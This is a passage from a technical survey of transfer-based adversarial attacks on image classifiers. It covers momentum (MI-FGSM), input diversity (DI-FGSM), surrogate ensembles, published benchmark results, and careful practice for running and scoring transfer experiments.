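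Wang, Ren and colleagues prove that momentum weakens interactions for a revised rule that steps along the average of past gradients. The follow-up, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022), extends the argument to eleven other methods and states that it ignores the sign and clipping operations. In MI-FGSM, the sign operation turns steadier directions into a larger perturbation. The proof therefore omits this effect, which is the most important one to rule out, and the matched-size comparison is still the more informative test.

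### Attacking several surrogates at once

To attack K surrogates at once, Dong and colleagues averaged their logits,

l(x) = w₁·l₁(x) + … + w_K·l_K(x)

where the weights w are non-negative and add up to 1. They then computed one softmax and one cross-entropy loss from the result and ran MI-FGSM on it as if it were a single model. They compared this with averaging the networks' probabilities, as Liu and colleagues had done, and with averaging their losses. Each test used three of the normally trained networks as surrogates and the fourth as victim:

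| Victim | MI-FGSM, logits | MI-FGSM, probabilities | MI-FGSM, losses | I-FGSM, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 87.9% | 83.3% | 81.9% | 72.1% |
| Inception v4 | 81.2% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 61.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 76.5% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 54.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 69.6% | 67.0% | 65.2% | 43.5% |

Averaging logits worked best every time, which Dong and colleagues attribute to logits carrying finer detail. A more specific reason may be how each method weights the surrogates' gradients. For example, with two surrogates and two labels, one surrogate might give the true label a probability of 0.99 while the other, already fooled, gives it 0.10. When the attacker averages losses, each network's gradient is multiplied by one minus its own probability, which is 0.01 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The fooled network therefore gets 90 times the weight of the network not yet fooled.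 When the attacker averages logits, both gradients are multiplied by the same factor.

The table also shows that the gains from momentum and ensembles combine. With three surrogates, momentum still raised the success rate by 16 to 26 percentage points over I-FGSM.

Ensembles also helped against adversarially trained victims. With 20 iterations and the other six models as surrogates for each victim, MI-FGSM fooled the three adversarially trained networks on 37.6, 40.3 and 23.3 percent of images, about twice I-FGSM's rates. However, each victim was similar to some of its surrogates. Two of the six had gone through the same kind of adversarial training, and at least one had the same architecture as the victim.

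### The 2017 competition

Google Brain organised a contest between attacks and defences for the 2017 NIPS conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), written jointly by the organisers and leading teams, describes its rules and results. Each attack was a program that altered images without access to the defences. The organisers ran every attack on 5,000 unpublished images, in batches of 100 with ε set to 4, 8, 12 or 16 for each batch, and then ran every defence on the altered images. An untargeted attack scored a point each time a defence misclassified one of its images.

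Dong's team from Tsinghua University finished first of 91 entries in the untargeted track, with a score of 0.782 out of 1. The runner-up scored 0.777 and the organisers' FGSM baseline scored 0.346. The team also won the defence track and, with a modified update rule, the targeted attack track.

The winning untargeted entry ran MI-FGSM for ten iterations with μ = 1 on the averaged logits of eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. Its score therefore reflects both momentum and the ensemble, and the contest did not measure their separate contributions. The winner was not the most dependable attack, since its lowest success rate against any defence was 13.6 percent, compared with 34.1 percent for the runner-up. The published descriptions of the winning entry disagree about one network, which matters to anyone reproducing it. Dong and colleagues list ResNet-152, while Kurakin and colleagues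 list ResNet-101.

The win helped make MI-FGSM a standard reference, and later papers adopted its settings. According to Zhang, Yao and Wang, these include the default of ten iterations.

### Changes to the momentum rule

Many later attacks keep the running sum but change what is added to it. Lin, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*, introduced NI-FGSM, which computes each new gradient not at xₜ but further along the running sum, at xₜ + α·μ·gₜ. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability through Enhanced Momentum*, introduced EMI-FGSM, which adds the average gradient at 11 points along the direction of the previous iteration's average gradient. When they crafted adversarial examples on Inception v3 and tested them on Inception v4, MI-FGSM succeeded on 44.5 percent of images, NI-FGSM on 51.9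 percent and EMI-FGSM on 72.7 percent. EMI-FGSM computes 11 gradients per iteration while the other two compute one, so the three attacks did not use equal computation.

NI-FGSM is also sensitive to how the code normalizes the gradient. Dividing by the L1 norm or by the mean absolute entry produces the same images in MI-FGSM, but can produce different images in NI-FGSM. An image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 values, so after division by the L1 norm the average absolute entry of a gradient is about 0.000004. With α at 1.6, the shift α·μ·gₜ then averages less than a ten-thousandth of a brightness level, and NI-FGSM is practically the same as MI-FGSM. If the code divides by the mean absolute entry instead, the shift can be as large as a normal step or larger.

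Zhang, Yao and Wang ran MI-FGSM briefly from five random points near the clean image and averaged the resulting sums. They then ran the real attack from the clean image, starting the sum at that average instead of zero. Average transfer from VGG-16 rose from 55.6 to 64.4 percent, but the attack required about 50 percent more computation.

Tao and colleagues object to the sign function because attacks that use it may fail to converge even on simple convex problems. They also object to making α depend on T, since an attacker who wants to compare five iterations with ten has to run the attack twice. Their alternative, AdaMI, scales each entry of the running sum by a moving average of its own past size, and they prove that it converges on convex problems. They also report better transfer, but the proof does not explain it, because the loss of a deep network is not convex and getting closer to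 the surrogate's maximum loss does not guarantee fooling a different model.

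## DI-FGSM: adding random resizing and padding

Unlike momentum, which changes how an attack uses its gradients, DI-FGSM changes the image on which the surrogate computes them. At each iteration, it may give the surrogate a slightly enlarged and shifted copy of the working image, then use the gradient from that copy to update the working image. Xie and colleagues found that this improved transfer from Inception v3 to Inception v4 almost as much as momentum did, and that combining the two worked far better than either alone.

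### One iteration

DI-FGSM has the same starting point, step and projection as I-FGSM. Its one addition is a random function D, which returns a transformed copy of the image with probability p and the unchanged image otherwise. Xie and colleagues worked with images of 299 by 299 pixels, the usual input size of Inception v3, and set p to 0.5. To make a copy, the attack picks a whole number from 299 to 329, resizes the image to that many pixels on each side, and places it at random in a frame of 330 by 330 pixels. Zeros fill the rest of the frame. The update is then

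xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(D(xₜ), y)))

where "clip" stands for the projection onto the L∞ limit and the valid pixel range.

The gradient is taken with respect to the original-size image xₜ, so backpropagation has to continue through the padding and resizing. For example, suppose the attack stretches a row of two pixels, (120, 80), to three by repeating the nearest value, then adds a zero in front to give (0, 120, 120, 80). If the gradient at these four positions is (0.4, −0.3, 0.1, 0.2), the first entry is discarded because it belongs to the padding, which no original pixel controls. The next two entries both belong to the first pixel and add up to −0.2, and the last belongs to the second pixel. With α = 1, the sign step gives the new working image (119, 81).

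The working image still has two pixels, because the attack uses the padded copy only to compute a gradient and then discards it. The adversarial example therefore has the same size as the clean image and no border, and the victim receives it in that form. If the code saved the padded copy instead, the L∞ limit would be meaningless, because most pixels would no longer line up with those in the clean photograph.

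The attack makes a new random draw at each iteration. Over ten iterations at p = 0.5, it uses a transformed copy five times on average, and between four and six times in 66 percent of runs. About one run in a thousand uses no transformed copies and is identical to I-FGSM. The code that Xie and colleagues released makes one draw per iteration for a whole batch, ten images by default, so an unusual series of draws affects all ten images.

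### Data augmentation and averaging over transformations

The idea comes from data augmentation, which means training a network on randomly cropped, resized or rotated versions of each photograph so that it does not memorise incidental details. Xie and colleagues accepted the explanation that I-FGSM transfers poorly because of overfitting, and they applied the same remedy. Because DI-FGSM optimises the image instead of the network, the transformations in effect vary the network, since feeding a resized copy to the surrogate is the same as attacking a surrogate with a resizing layer in front. The image is therefore optimised against a small set of networks, though they all share the same weights and are much more alike than separately trained surrogates.

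Work on defences also motivated DI-FGSM. Researchers had found that simple image transformations often make adversarial examples harmless, and Xie's entry in the 2017 competition defended a classifier by randomly resizing and padding its inputs. An adversarial image that still fools the surrogate after such changes should be less fragile. The group also tried rotation and flipping, but resizing with padding produced the examples that transferred best.

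DI-FGSM resembles expectation over transformation (EOT), a method for making adversarial examples that still work after changes such as rotation. EOT averages the gradient over many random transformations before each step, whereas DI-FGSM draws at most one transformation per step and so computes no more gradients than I-FGSM. EOT had been a white-box method aimed at robustness to the transformations themselves, but Xie and colleagues wanted adversarial examples that transfer to other networks.

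The gradient from a single random copy is noisier than an average over several copies. Wang and colleagues note that transformations add variance to the gradient and that accumulating gradients from several copies reduces this variance. Many later input-transformation attacks do this within each iteration. Momentum has a similar effect across iterations, because its running sum combines gradients from different copies.

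### The combined attack and its special cases

M-DI-FGSM replaces the gradient in MI-FGSM's running sum with the gradient from the random copy:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓJ(D(xₜ), y) ÷ ‖∇ₓJ(D(xₜ), y)‖₁

Both gradients in the formula come from the same draw of D, so the attack computes only one. The image then moves by α · sign(gₜ₊₁), with projection as before. All the other attacks in the family are special cases:

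| Attack | Decay factor μ | Probability p | Iterations T |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-DI-FGSM | 1 | 0.5 | several |
| MI-FGSM | 1 | 0 | several |
| DI-FGSM | 0 | 0.5 | several |
| I-FGSM | 0 | 0 | several |
| FGSM | any | 0 | 1, with α = ε |

Momentum makes no difference in the last row because the running sum starts at zero. The other two conditions matter because a single iteration with p above 0 may take its gradient from a transformed copy, and one with α = 1 would change each pixel value by only 1.

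Setting p to 0 provides a simple test of a DI-FGSM implementation. With the same starting point, step size and number of iterations, the implementation should then produce the same images as I-FGSM, apart from rounding differences.

### Results from a single surrogate

Xie and colleagues tested the attacks on 5,000 ImageNet validation images that all seven of their networks classified correctly. They used the same seven models as Dong and colleagues, with ε = 15, α = 1 and μ = 1. For the number of iterations they followed a rule from Kurakin and colleagues, the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which their code rounds down to 18 here. With Inception v3 as surrogate, the success rates were:

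| Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | DI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | M-DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 (surrogate) | 64.6% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Inception v4 | 23.5% | 14.8% | 35.5% | 36.6% | 63.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 21.7% | 11.6% | 27.8% | 34.5% | 59.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 21.7% | 8.9% | 21.4% | 27.5% | 47.9% |
| Inception v3, adversarially trained with 3 other models | 8.0% | 3.3% | 5.5% | 8.9% | 14.3% |
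| Inception v3, adversarially trained with 4 other models | 7.5% | 2.9% | 5.2% | 8.4% | 14.0% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | 3.6% | 1.5% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 7.0% |

DI-FGSM more than doubled I-FGSM's success rate on each normally trained victim without lowering the success rate on the surrogate. MI-FGSM beat DI-FGSM in nine of the twelve pairings of normally trained networks, while DI-FGSM did better in the three where ResNet-152 was the surrogate. DI-FGSM did worse than one-step FGSM against the adversarially trained models in the table.

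In the Inception v4 row, input diversity added 20.7 percentage points to I-FGSM and 27.3 to MI-FGSM. This is the clearest evidence that input diversity and momentum make partly separate contributions, because if both fixed the same fault in I-FGSM, using them together would do little better than using one.

The second gain is larger partly because it starts from a higher success rate, where the same improvement makes the attack succeed on more images. Comparing odds (successes per failure) is fairer. Input diversity multiplied I-FGSM's odds by 3.2, and momentum multiplied them by 3.3. If the two were independent in their effect on the odds, together they would multiply them by 10.5, for a success rate of 64.6 percent, compared with the actual 63.9 percent. The same calculation predicts 60.7 percent on Inception-ResNet v2 and 51.4 percent on ResNet-152, again slightly above the actual rates.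 With Inception-ResNet v2 as surrogate and Inception v3 as victim, the gap is wider (77.8 percent predicted, 71.2 percent observed), so the two additions overlap somewhat.

This arithmetic cannot identify the mechanisms. Perturbation size may account for part of momentum's benefit, but it is a less likely explanation for DI-FGSM. Gradients from changing copies of the image should reverse sign more often, which would leave more pixel values short of their limits. Xie and colleagues did not report perturbation norms that would settle this. Their untested hypothesis is that networks trained on the same data share the structure of their decision boundaries, and that an image that still fools a network after small transformations lies in a wider region of error, where other networks are more likely to err too.

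Two further results suggest that the benefit does not depend on the original set-up. Xie and colleagues added input diversity to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses optimisation without sign steps, and its transfer success rate from Inception v3 to Inception v4 rose from 5.7 to 16.8 percent. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, which used ResNet-50 as surrogate and 224-pixel images, adding input diversity to MI-FGSM raised the success rate from 57.9 to 71.0 percent on VGG-16 and from 14.5 to 27.5 percent on ViT, a vision transformer that processes an image as a grid of patches. The success rate on the surrogate fell from 99.9 to 98.7 percent.

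### Ensembles and the cost on the surrogates

The cost on the surrogates is larger when there are several of them. Xie and colleagues made images on six of their seven networks by averaging the logits, then tested them both on that ensemble and on the seventh network:

| Network held out | Tested on | I-FGSM | DI-FGSM | MI-FGSM | M-DI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | the six surrogates | 96.6% | 88.9% | 96.9% | 90.1% |
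| Inception v3 | the held-out network | 43.7% | 69.9% | 71.4% | 80.7% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | the six surrogates | 94.3% | 93.2% | 94.6% | 94.9% |
| Inception-ResNet v2, adversarially trained | the held-out network | 8.8% | 30.4% | 15.8% | 39.4% |

In the first case, input diversity lowered the success rate on the surrogates by about 7 points. In the second, it lowered it by about a point at most, and DI-FGSM fooled the held-out network 1.9 times as often as MI-FGSM did. DI-FGSM also beat MI-FGSM on the other two adversarially trained networks when they were held out, whereas MI-FGSM did better on those two when Inception v3 was the only surrogate.

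The drop in white-box success matters only if the victim might be one of the surrogates. Xie and colleagues recommend p = 1 when the victim is a completely unknown network, and a moderate p when the attack must also maintain a high success rate on the surrogates, such as 90 percent.

Xie et al. also reran part of the 2017 competition with the winning MI-FGSM ensemble, adding input diversity at p = 0.4. The average success rate rose from 66.4 to 73.0 percent, the paper's headline result. However, three of the six models in that average were also surrogates, and success rates on those three fell slightly. On the three competition defences, the average rose from 35.7 to 51.4 percent. The largest gain, from 45.7 to 69.8 percent, was against Xie's own defence, which randomly resizes and pads its inputs just as the attack does. Against the competition's winning defence, a denoising network, the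 gain was only 5 points, and DI-FGSM without momentum did better than the combined attack.

### Probability, iterations and step size

Xie and colleagues tested these settings only on ensembles. As p rose from 0 to 1, success on held-out networks increased and success on the surrogates fell. Even a small p improved transfer substantially while reducing success on the surrogates only slightly.

They then increased the iterations from 15 to 31, with α fixed at 1 and p at 0.5. DI-FGSM improved on surrogate and held-out networks alike. M-DI-FGSM also improved, except on adversarially trained victims, where its success rate stopped rising. Its lead over DI-FGSM narrowed. These gains alone do not show that random resizing and padding prevent overfitting, because I-FGSM also transfers better with more iterations when the step size stays fixed.

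In a third test, the number of iterations T was ε/α, so smaller steps meant more iterations. Dong and colleagues had found that I-FGSM transferred less well as T grew under this rule. Here, as the steps got smaller, DI-FGSM's transfer rate hardly changed and M-DI-FGSM's improved. This is better evidence that input diversity protects against the decline, but Dong and colleagues had used a single surrogate, so the ensemble used here may have provided some of the protection.

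### When input diversity hurts

The single surrogates discussed so far all had ordinary training. In *The Scissors Effect*, Jiang and Chen (2026) tested whether input diversity also helps with adversarially trained surrogates. They ran MI-FGSM with and without input diversity on 1,000 ImageNet images, with ε = 16, ten iterations and five random seeds, and averaged the results over four victims with ordinary training. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate, input diversity at p = 1 raised the success rate from 44.0 to 58.6 percent. With an adversarially trained surrogate, it lowered the average rate from 76.0 to 65.7 percent and reduced the rate on every victim.

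Jiang and Chen propose that resizing shifts the gradient away from its direction on the unmodified image by a similar amount for both kinds of surrogate. For a standard network, random copies also smooth out noise in the gradient, which more than makes up for the shift. An adversarially trained network has little such noise, so there is little benefit to offset the shift. They present this only as a candidate explanation. The pattern also held on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, where the effects were within 1.5 points of zero.

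The advice to use p = 1 against an unfamiliar victim therefore assumes a normally trained surrogate. With an adversarially trained one, leaving input diversity on may make the attack look weaker and the defence stronger than they are. Both versions are worth running, since setting p = 0 in the same code gives MI-FGSM.

### What "DI" and "DIM" mean

Xie and colleagues used the name DI²-FGSM for input diversity alone and M-DI²-FGSM for the version with momentum. Later papers use "DIM", short for diverse inputs method, inconsistently. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) includes momentum in DIM, and Wang and colleagues run their DIM on top of MI-FGSM. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Resized-Diverse-Inputs, Diversity-Ensemble and Region Fitting* (Zou, Pan and colleagues, 2021) uses "DIM" for the transformation alone, although its "TI-DIM" includes momentum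 and another technique.

The name DI-FGSM can refer to an attack with or without momentum. The DIFGSM attack in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, omits momentum by default because its decay factor is set to 0, whereas the attack that Jiang and Chen call DI-FGSM includes it.

On Inception v4, the two versions differed by 28 points. A new attack that uses momentum could therefore appear to beat "DI" by a wide margin even if most of that margin came from momentum. Results tables need to list μ and p for every row, whatever the attacks are called.

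### Resizing for 224-pixel models

Many current models take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so the original numbers need adapting. Keeping the same proportions gives a random side from 224 to 246 and a frame of 247. Convolutional networks can usually process the larger frame, but a standard vision transformer expects a fixed number of patches and cannot. Researchers have therefore changed the operation in two ways:

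| Version | Side after resizing | Padded frame | Size the network receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original proportions | 224 to 246 | 247 | 247 |
| Same, then resized back | 224 to 246 | 247 | 224 |
| Shrunk to as little as 0.9 of the side | about 201 to 223 | 224 | 224 |

The last two versions are similar because both shrink the image by up to a tenth inside a 224-pixel frame. The original version keeps the image the same size or enlarges it.

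Zou and colleagues introduced the version that resizes back, which they call RDIM. They also dropped p, so every iteration uses a transformed copy, and tried larger frames of up to 500 pixels for 299-pixel images. Larger frames reduced transfer for RDIM, both on its own and with momentum, and helped only when combined with a method that blurs the gradient. A bigger transformation therefore may not strengthen the plain baseline.

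Jiang and Chen used the shrinking version with a rate of 0.9, so their finding about adversarially trained surrogates does not come from the original enlarging operation. Torchattacks also sets its resize rate to 0.9 by default, with p = 0.5, ε = 8, α = 2 and ten iterations. Running M-DI-FGSM under the usual transfer settings requires raising ε to 16, lowering α to 1.6 and setting the decay factor to 1.

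TransferAttack, the library behind the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, resizes all images to 224 pixels and runs DIM with ε = 16, α = 1.6 and ten iterations. The paper describes the transformation only as random resizing and then padding to a fixed size, and refers readers to the code for each attack's remaining settings. Anyone reporting a DIM result from the library should therefore record the resize rate and p from the version they ran.

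Implementations can also differ in smaller ways. The original code by Xie and colleagues scales pixel values to between −1 and 1, so padding with zeros produces a mid-grey border, while on a scale from 0 to 1 it produces a black one. The code resizes by copying the nearest pixel, but other implementations may blend neighbouring pixels. It also uses the surrogate's prediction in the first iteration as the true label, which can be wrong if the surrogate misclassifies the image or its first random copy. Supplying the dataset's label avoids that error.

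## Setting up and scoring a transfer experiment

To compare two attacks, a researcher must choose the images, the surrogate, the victims, ε, the step size, the number of iterations, the random seeds and how to count successes. Several of these choices can change a baseline's success rate by ten percentage points or more.

### The common untargeted setting

For their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues followed what they describe as common practice. They attacked 1,000 images with ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ε = 16, α = 1.6 and T = 10. Papers often write ε and α as 16/255 and 1.6/255 because their code scales pixel values to between 0 and 1. The victims were five defences and seven normally trained networks. Of the defences, AT is an adversarially trained network, RS (randomised smoothing) takes a vote over noisy copies of the image, and HGD, NRP and DiffPure try to remove the perturbation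 before classification.

| Model tested | FGSM | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (surrogate) | 49.2% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 98.7% |
| VGG-16 | 54.6% | 36.5% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| MobileNet v2 | 48.2% | 33.6% | 53.4% | 66.2% |
| Inception v3 | 32.8% | 17.7% | 37.4% | 57.1% |
| ViT | 11.9% | 7.5% | 14.5% | 27.5% |
| PiT | 14.1% | 11.7% | 22.5% | 39.7% |
| Visformer | 18.7% | 14.4% | 26.2% | 49.5% |
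| Swin | 19.4% | 15.7% | 28.1% | 45.3% |
| AT | 40.0% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| HGD | 8.8% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 42.0% |
| RS | 26.8% | 26.2% | 27.4% | 28.8% |
| NRP | 53.1% | 42.3% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
| DiffPure | 15.8% | 8.7% | 13.3% | 19.9% |

DIM here includes momentum, so it is M-DI-FGSM. It beat MI-FGSM on every victim except NRP, where the two were nearly equal. I-FGSM did worse than one-step FGSM on all twelve victims.

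### Why scores cannot be copied between papers

The two conflicting scores for MI-FGSM from Inception v3 to Inception v4 came from experiments that differed in several ways:

| | Dong and colleagues | Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| ε | 16 | 15 |
| Step size α | 1.6 | 1 |
| Iterations T | 10 | 18 |
| Decay factor μ | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 28.2% | 23.5% |
| I-FGSM | 22.8% | 14.8% |
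| MI-FGSM | 48.8% | 36.6% |

The two groups also drew their test images separately, and their code may have differed, since Xie and colleagues refer to the CleverHans library for the baseline attacks. Neither paper changed these settings one at a time to match the other, so it is unknown how much of the 12-point gap each one caused. Step size and number of iterations are unlikely to explain the whole gap, because FGSM requires choosing neither and its two scores still differ by almost 5 points.

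MI-FGSM's lead over I-FGSM was 26.0 points for Dong and colleagues and 21.8 for Xie and colleagues, and it varied less than MI-FGSM's own score. The practical reason to rerun the baseline is that much of what differs between two laboratories affects all the attacks, so it cancels out of the comparison when one laboratory runs them all.

### Images

The benchmark's 1,000 images come from an "ImageNet-compatible" set of photographs labelled with ImageNet's classes. At that sample size, a success rate near 50 percent has a 95 percent margin of error of about 3 percentage points, compared with about 1.4 points for 5,000 images.

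Comparing two attacks on the same images can be more precise than this, because only the images on which they disagree matter. MI-FGSM leads I-FGSM on the AT victim by 0.9 points, or nine images. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if MI-FGSM fooled AT on nine extra images and lost none, but a plausible one if it gained 59 and lost 50. The success rates are the same in both cases, so the researcher needs to keep the result for each image, not just the totals.

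### Surrogate and victims

The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice between two baselines. Zhang, Yao and Wang ran I-FGSM and MI-FGSM from four surrogates at the default settings and averaged the results over several victims:

| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | Lead of MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 36.1% | 55.6% | 19.5 points |
| ResNet-18 | 41.4% | 62.1% | 20.7 points |
| ViT | 45.6% | 66.2% | 20.6 points |
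| DenseNet-121 | 61.4% | 79.6% | 18.2 points |

I-FGSM on DenseNet-121 did better than MI-FGSM on VGG-16. The lead of MI-FGSM barely changed, though, which again suggests that differences carry over between set-ups better than scores do. (The victims were not quite the same in each row. The paper lists seven models in all but says that it tested the VGG-16 images on "the other seven", so the exact membership of the averages is unclear.)

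Victims that resemble the surrogate make every attack look strong. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on 18 victims of four broad types. PGD examples made on ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network with skip connections, on 49.0 percent of images, but fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 on only 2.3 percent. The ranking of the attacks also depended on the victim. With the same surrogate, input diversity had a higher success rate than momentum on VGG-16 (76.3 percent against 62.0), but a lower one on a version of ResNet-34 converted into a spiking network, whose units communicate in pulses (66.5 percent against 76.0). Tests on three or four convolutional networks, which were normal for years, could not have revealed these differences.

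How images are preprocessed for the victim model also affects the measured strength of an attack. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found in *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* that earlier papers often fed adversarial images straight into the network, or only resized them. In deployment, preprocessing for a ResNet-50 typically resizes the image to 256 pixels a side and then keeps the central 224. When Li and colleagues applied each victim's usual preprocessing, average accuracy under I-FGSM rose from 86.2 to 87.8 percent, so skipping it had made the attack look slightly stronger than it was.

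The attacker cannot know how the victim model preprocesses its images. Li and colleagues advise resizing images for the surrogate without cropping them. Pixels outside a crop receive no gradient, so the attack never changes them. Keeping only the central 224 of 256 pixels in each direction would leave 23 percent of the image unchanged, and the victim's crop, if different, might include part of that border.

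### The perturbation limit

Most transfer papers set ε to 16, but Li and colleagues used 8 to make the changes harder to see. A smaller limit can also make the comparison more informative. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) observe in *SoK*, a survey of black-box attacks with new experiments, that almost all the attacks they tested approach 100 percent success on ordinary models when the limit is generous, which makes them hard to tell apart. When ε is halved to 8, success can fall below 60 percent and how the attacks compare can change. Yu and colleagues likewise found that an attack that transfers better at one limit does not always transfer better at another. Running the comparison at both 8 and 16 would show whether the result depends on the limit.

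### What tuning does to each baseline

Zhang, Yao and Wang varied the number of iterations T from 1 to 20 and the step size α from 0.8 to 1.2 times ε/T in the VGG-16 tests where tuning helped I-FGSM far more than MI-FGSM. The momentum attacks improved at first as T grew. Several also improved with somewhat larger steps, until the steps became too large to be useful within the perturbation limit ε.

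Even the tuned average, 51.6 percent, may understate I-FGSM's performance. Within those ranges, the steps could change a pixel value by a total of at most 0.8 to 1.2 times ε without projection. At the low end, ten steps of 1.28 add up to only 12.8, so no pixel could reach the limit of 16. Zhang, Benz and colleagues allowed a total change of up to five times ε without projection.

We learn less about the other two baselines from the tuning study. Zhang, Yao and Wang did not tune PGD with a random start. For DIM, they varied only the number of transformed copies per iteration, from 1 to 20, and the size of the padded frame. Extra copies made little difference. Adversarial examples transferred better when the frame's side was three times the image's than when it was the usual 1.1 times, unlike in Zou and colleagues' tests of RDIM.

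### How long to run the attack

Suya and colleagues object to fixing the number of iterations. They argue that a real attacker would let an attack run for as long as it kept improving, so researchers should run each attack until its success rate levels off and compare attacks by running time. This is good advice when the success rate rises and then flattens, but most of their evidence for longer runs comes from targeted attacks, which need many more iterations. In an untargeted test of a later variant of MI-FGSM against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success on the victim peaked at around ten iterations, while the loss on the surrogate kept rising until the end.

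Waiting for the success rate to plateau works for I-FGSM when α is fixed, because the rate rises with T and then flattens. When α is set to ε/T, the rate tends to fall as T grows, so waiting for a plateau would select some of the attack's worst settings.

A convenient way to test whether more iterations help is to fix α at 1.6, keep the projection on, and save the images every few iterations. The images saved after ten iterations are exactly those of the standard run, and the later ones show the effect of running longer. This doesn't work with α = ε/T. In a run planned for 20 iterations, each step is then 0.8, so no pixel value can have moved by more than 8 after ten iterations, and those images can't substitute for the images from a run planned for ten.

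I-FGSM, MI-FGSM and DI-FGSM take roughly the same time to run for the same number of iterations. An attack that averages several gradients per iteration takes longer, so its results should be reported with a gradient count or a running time.

### Keeping the test victims out of the tuning

A transfer attacker cannot measure an attack's success on the victims to decide when it has levelled off. Suya and colleagues found that success on the surrogate reached 100 percent almost immediately, long before success on the victims stopped improving, and they warn against using either surrogate success or surrogate loss as a stopping rule.

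Choosing settings on the test victims also inflates the reported success rate through luck. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, with a true success rate of 50 percent, and the researcher tests each on a fresh sample of 1,000 images. The best of the 20 will score about 53 percent on average. Testing every setting on the same images reduces this inflation, because the scores then tend to rise and fall together, but does not remove it. I-FGSM's 51.6 percent is therefore best read as what the attack could reach if the researcher knew the victims in advance.

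As in model training, the researcher should set aside some images and some victim models, such as MobileNet v2 and Swin, choose all the settings on those, and then run the attacks once on images and victims not used for tuning. Each attack should get the same number of trial settings. Otherwise, a carefully tuned new attack will be compared with a baseline that uses settings chosen in 2017.

### Random seeds

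I-FGSM and MI-FGSM contain no random element, so a second run should reproduce the first apart from small numerical differences. PGD with a random start and DI-FGSM use random numbers, so the researcher should run them with several seeds and report the mean and spread, as Jiang and Chen did with five. An image should not count as a success just because the attack fools the victim with one of the seeds, for the same reason that rules out restarts. Wang and colleagues mention neither seeds nor repeated runs in their evaluation settings, so a small gap between DIM and another attack in their benchmark is hard to interpret.

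Running more seeds does not compensate for using too few images. The spread between seeds measures the effect of the attack's own randomness, so it would be zero for MI-FGSM, which is deterministic, even on a sample of 20 images.

Li and colleagues also provide the most direct evidence on whether a random start helps transfer. They combined I-FGSM and PGD with many other components, using each of ten models as the surrogate. The two methods performed similarly, but PGD, with its random start, was slightly worse in most cases. Each attack ran for 100 steps of size 1 with ε = 8, so a shortage of steps cannot explain the result.

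### Clean error and the denominator

Wang and colleagues define the attack success rate as

(altered images that the victim misclassifies) ÷ (all altered images)

Measuring an attack's success by the victim's error rate on attacked images includes errors the victim would have made without the attack. A model's clean error is the share of unaltered images it misclassifies, and it is usually higher for adversarially trained (AT) networks than for ordinary ones. On the AT victim, I-FGSM scored 39.7 percent, MI-FGSM 40.6 and DIM 41.4. These scores could mean that each attack fooled a robust model about 40 percent of the time, or that the model misclassifies most of the images counted as successes even without an attack.

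Only the model's clean error on the same 1,000 images can show how many of the errors the attack caused. An untargeted attack should rarely correct a mistake, so the lowest score in a model's row is a rough upper bound on its clean error. For AT that bound is nearly 40 percent, and attacks whose scores differ greatly on other models score within two points of one another, as they would if most of the errors had nothing to do with the attack.

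Images that the victim misclassifies even without an attack can account for much of an attack's apparent success. Suppose the victim misclassifies 350 of the 1,000 clean images (an invented figure) and still gets all of them wrong after the attack. Then only 47 of I-FGSM's 397 errors are new, which is 7.2 percent of the 650 images the victim originally classified correctly.

| Assumed clean error of AT | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM |
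|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.7% | 40.6% | 41.4% |
| 20% | 24.6% | 25.8% | 26.8% |
| 35% | 7.2% | 8.6% | 9.8% |

An attack with the same published score could break the model on two images in five or on one in fourteen. DIM's relative advantage over I-FGSM in success rate also changes, from 4 percent in the first row to 36 percent in the last.

Subtracting the clean error from the score is only an approximation, because an altered image occasionally moves from a wrong label to the right one. A researcher with the result for each image can calculate the rate exactly:

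(images classified correctly when clean and wrongly when altered) ÷ (images classified correctly when clean)

Dong et al. and Xie et al. avoided the problem by using only images that all their models classified correctly, so every victim is tested on the same images and has a clean error of zero. But an image that one weak model misclassifies is then dropped for every model. If AT did misclassify 350 of the 1,000 images, adding it to the comparison would leave at most 650 for the other victims, and those would tend to be the easier ones. Earlier results would also no longer be comparable with new ones.

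Li and colleagues used 5,000 such images but reported the victim's accuracy instead of the attack's success rate, so that others could add victims later without selecting the images again. For the original ten models, accuracy and success rate add up to 100 percent. They would not for a newly added victim, because its accuracy under attack would also reflect its errors on clean images. Its clean accuracy should therefore appear next to its accuracy under attack.

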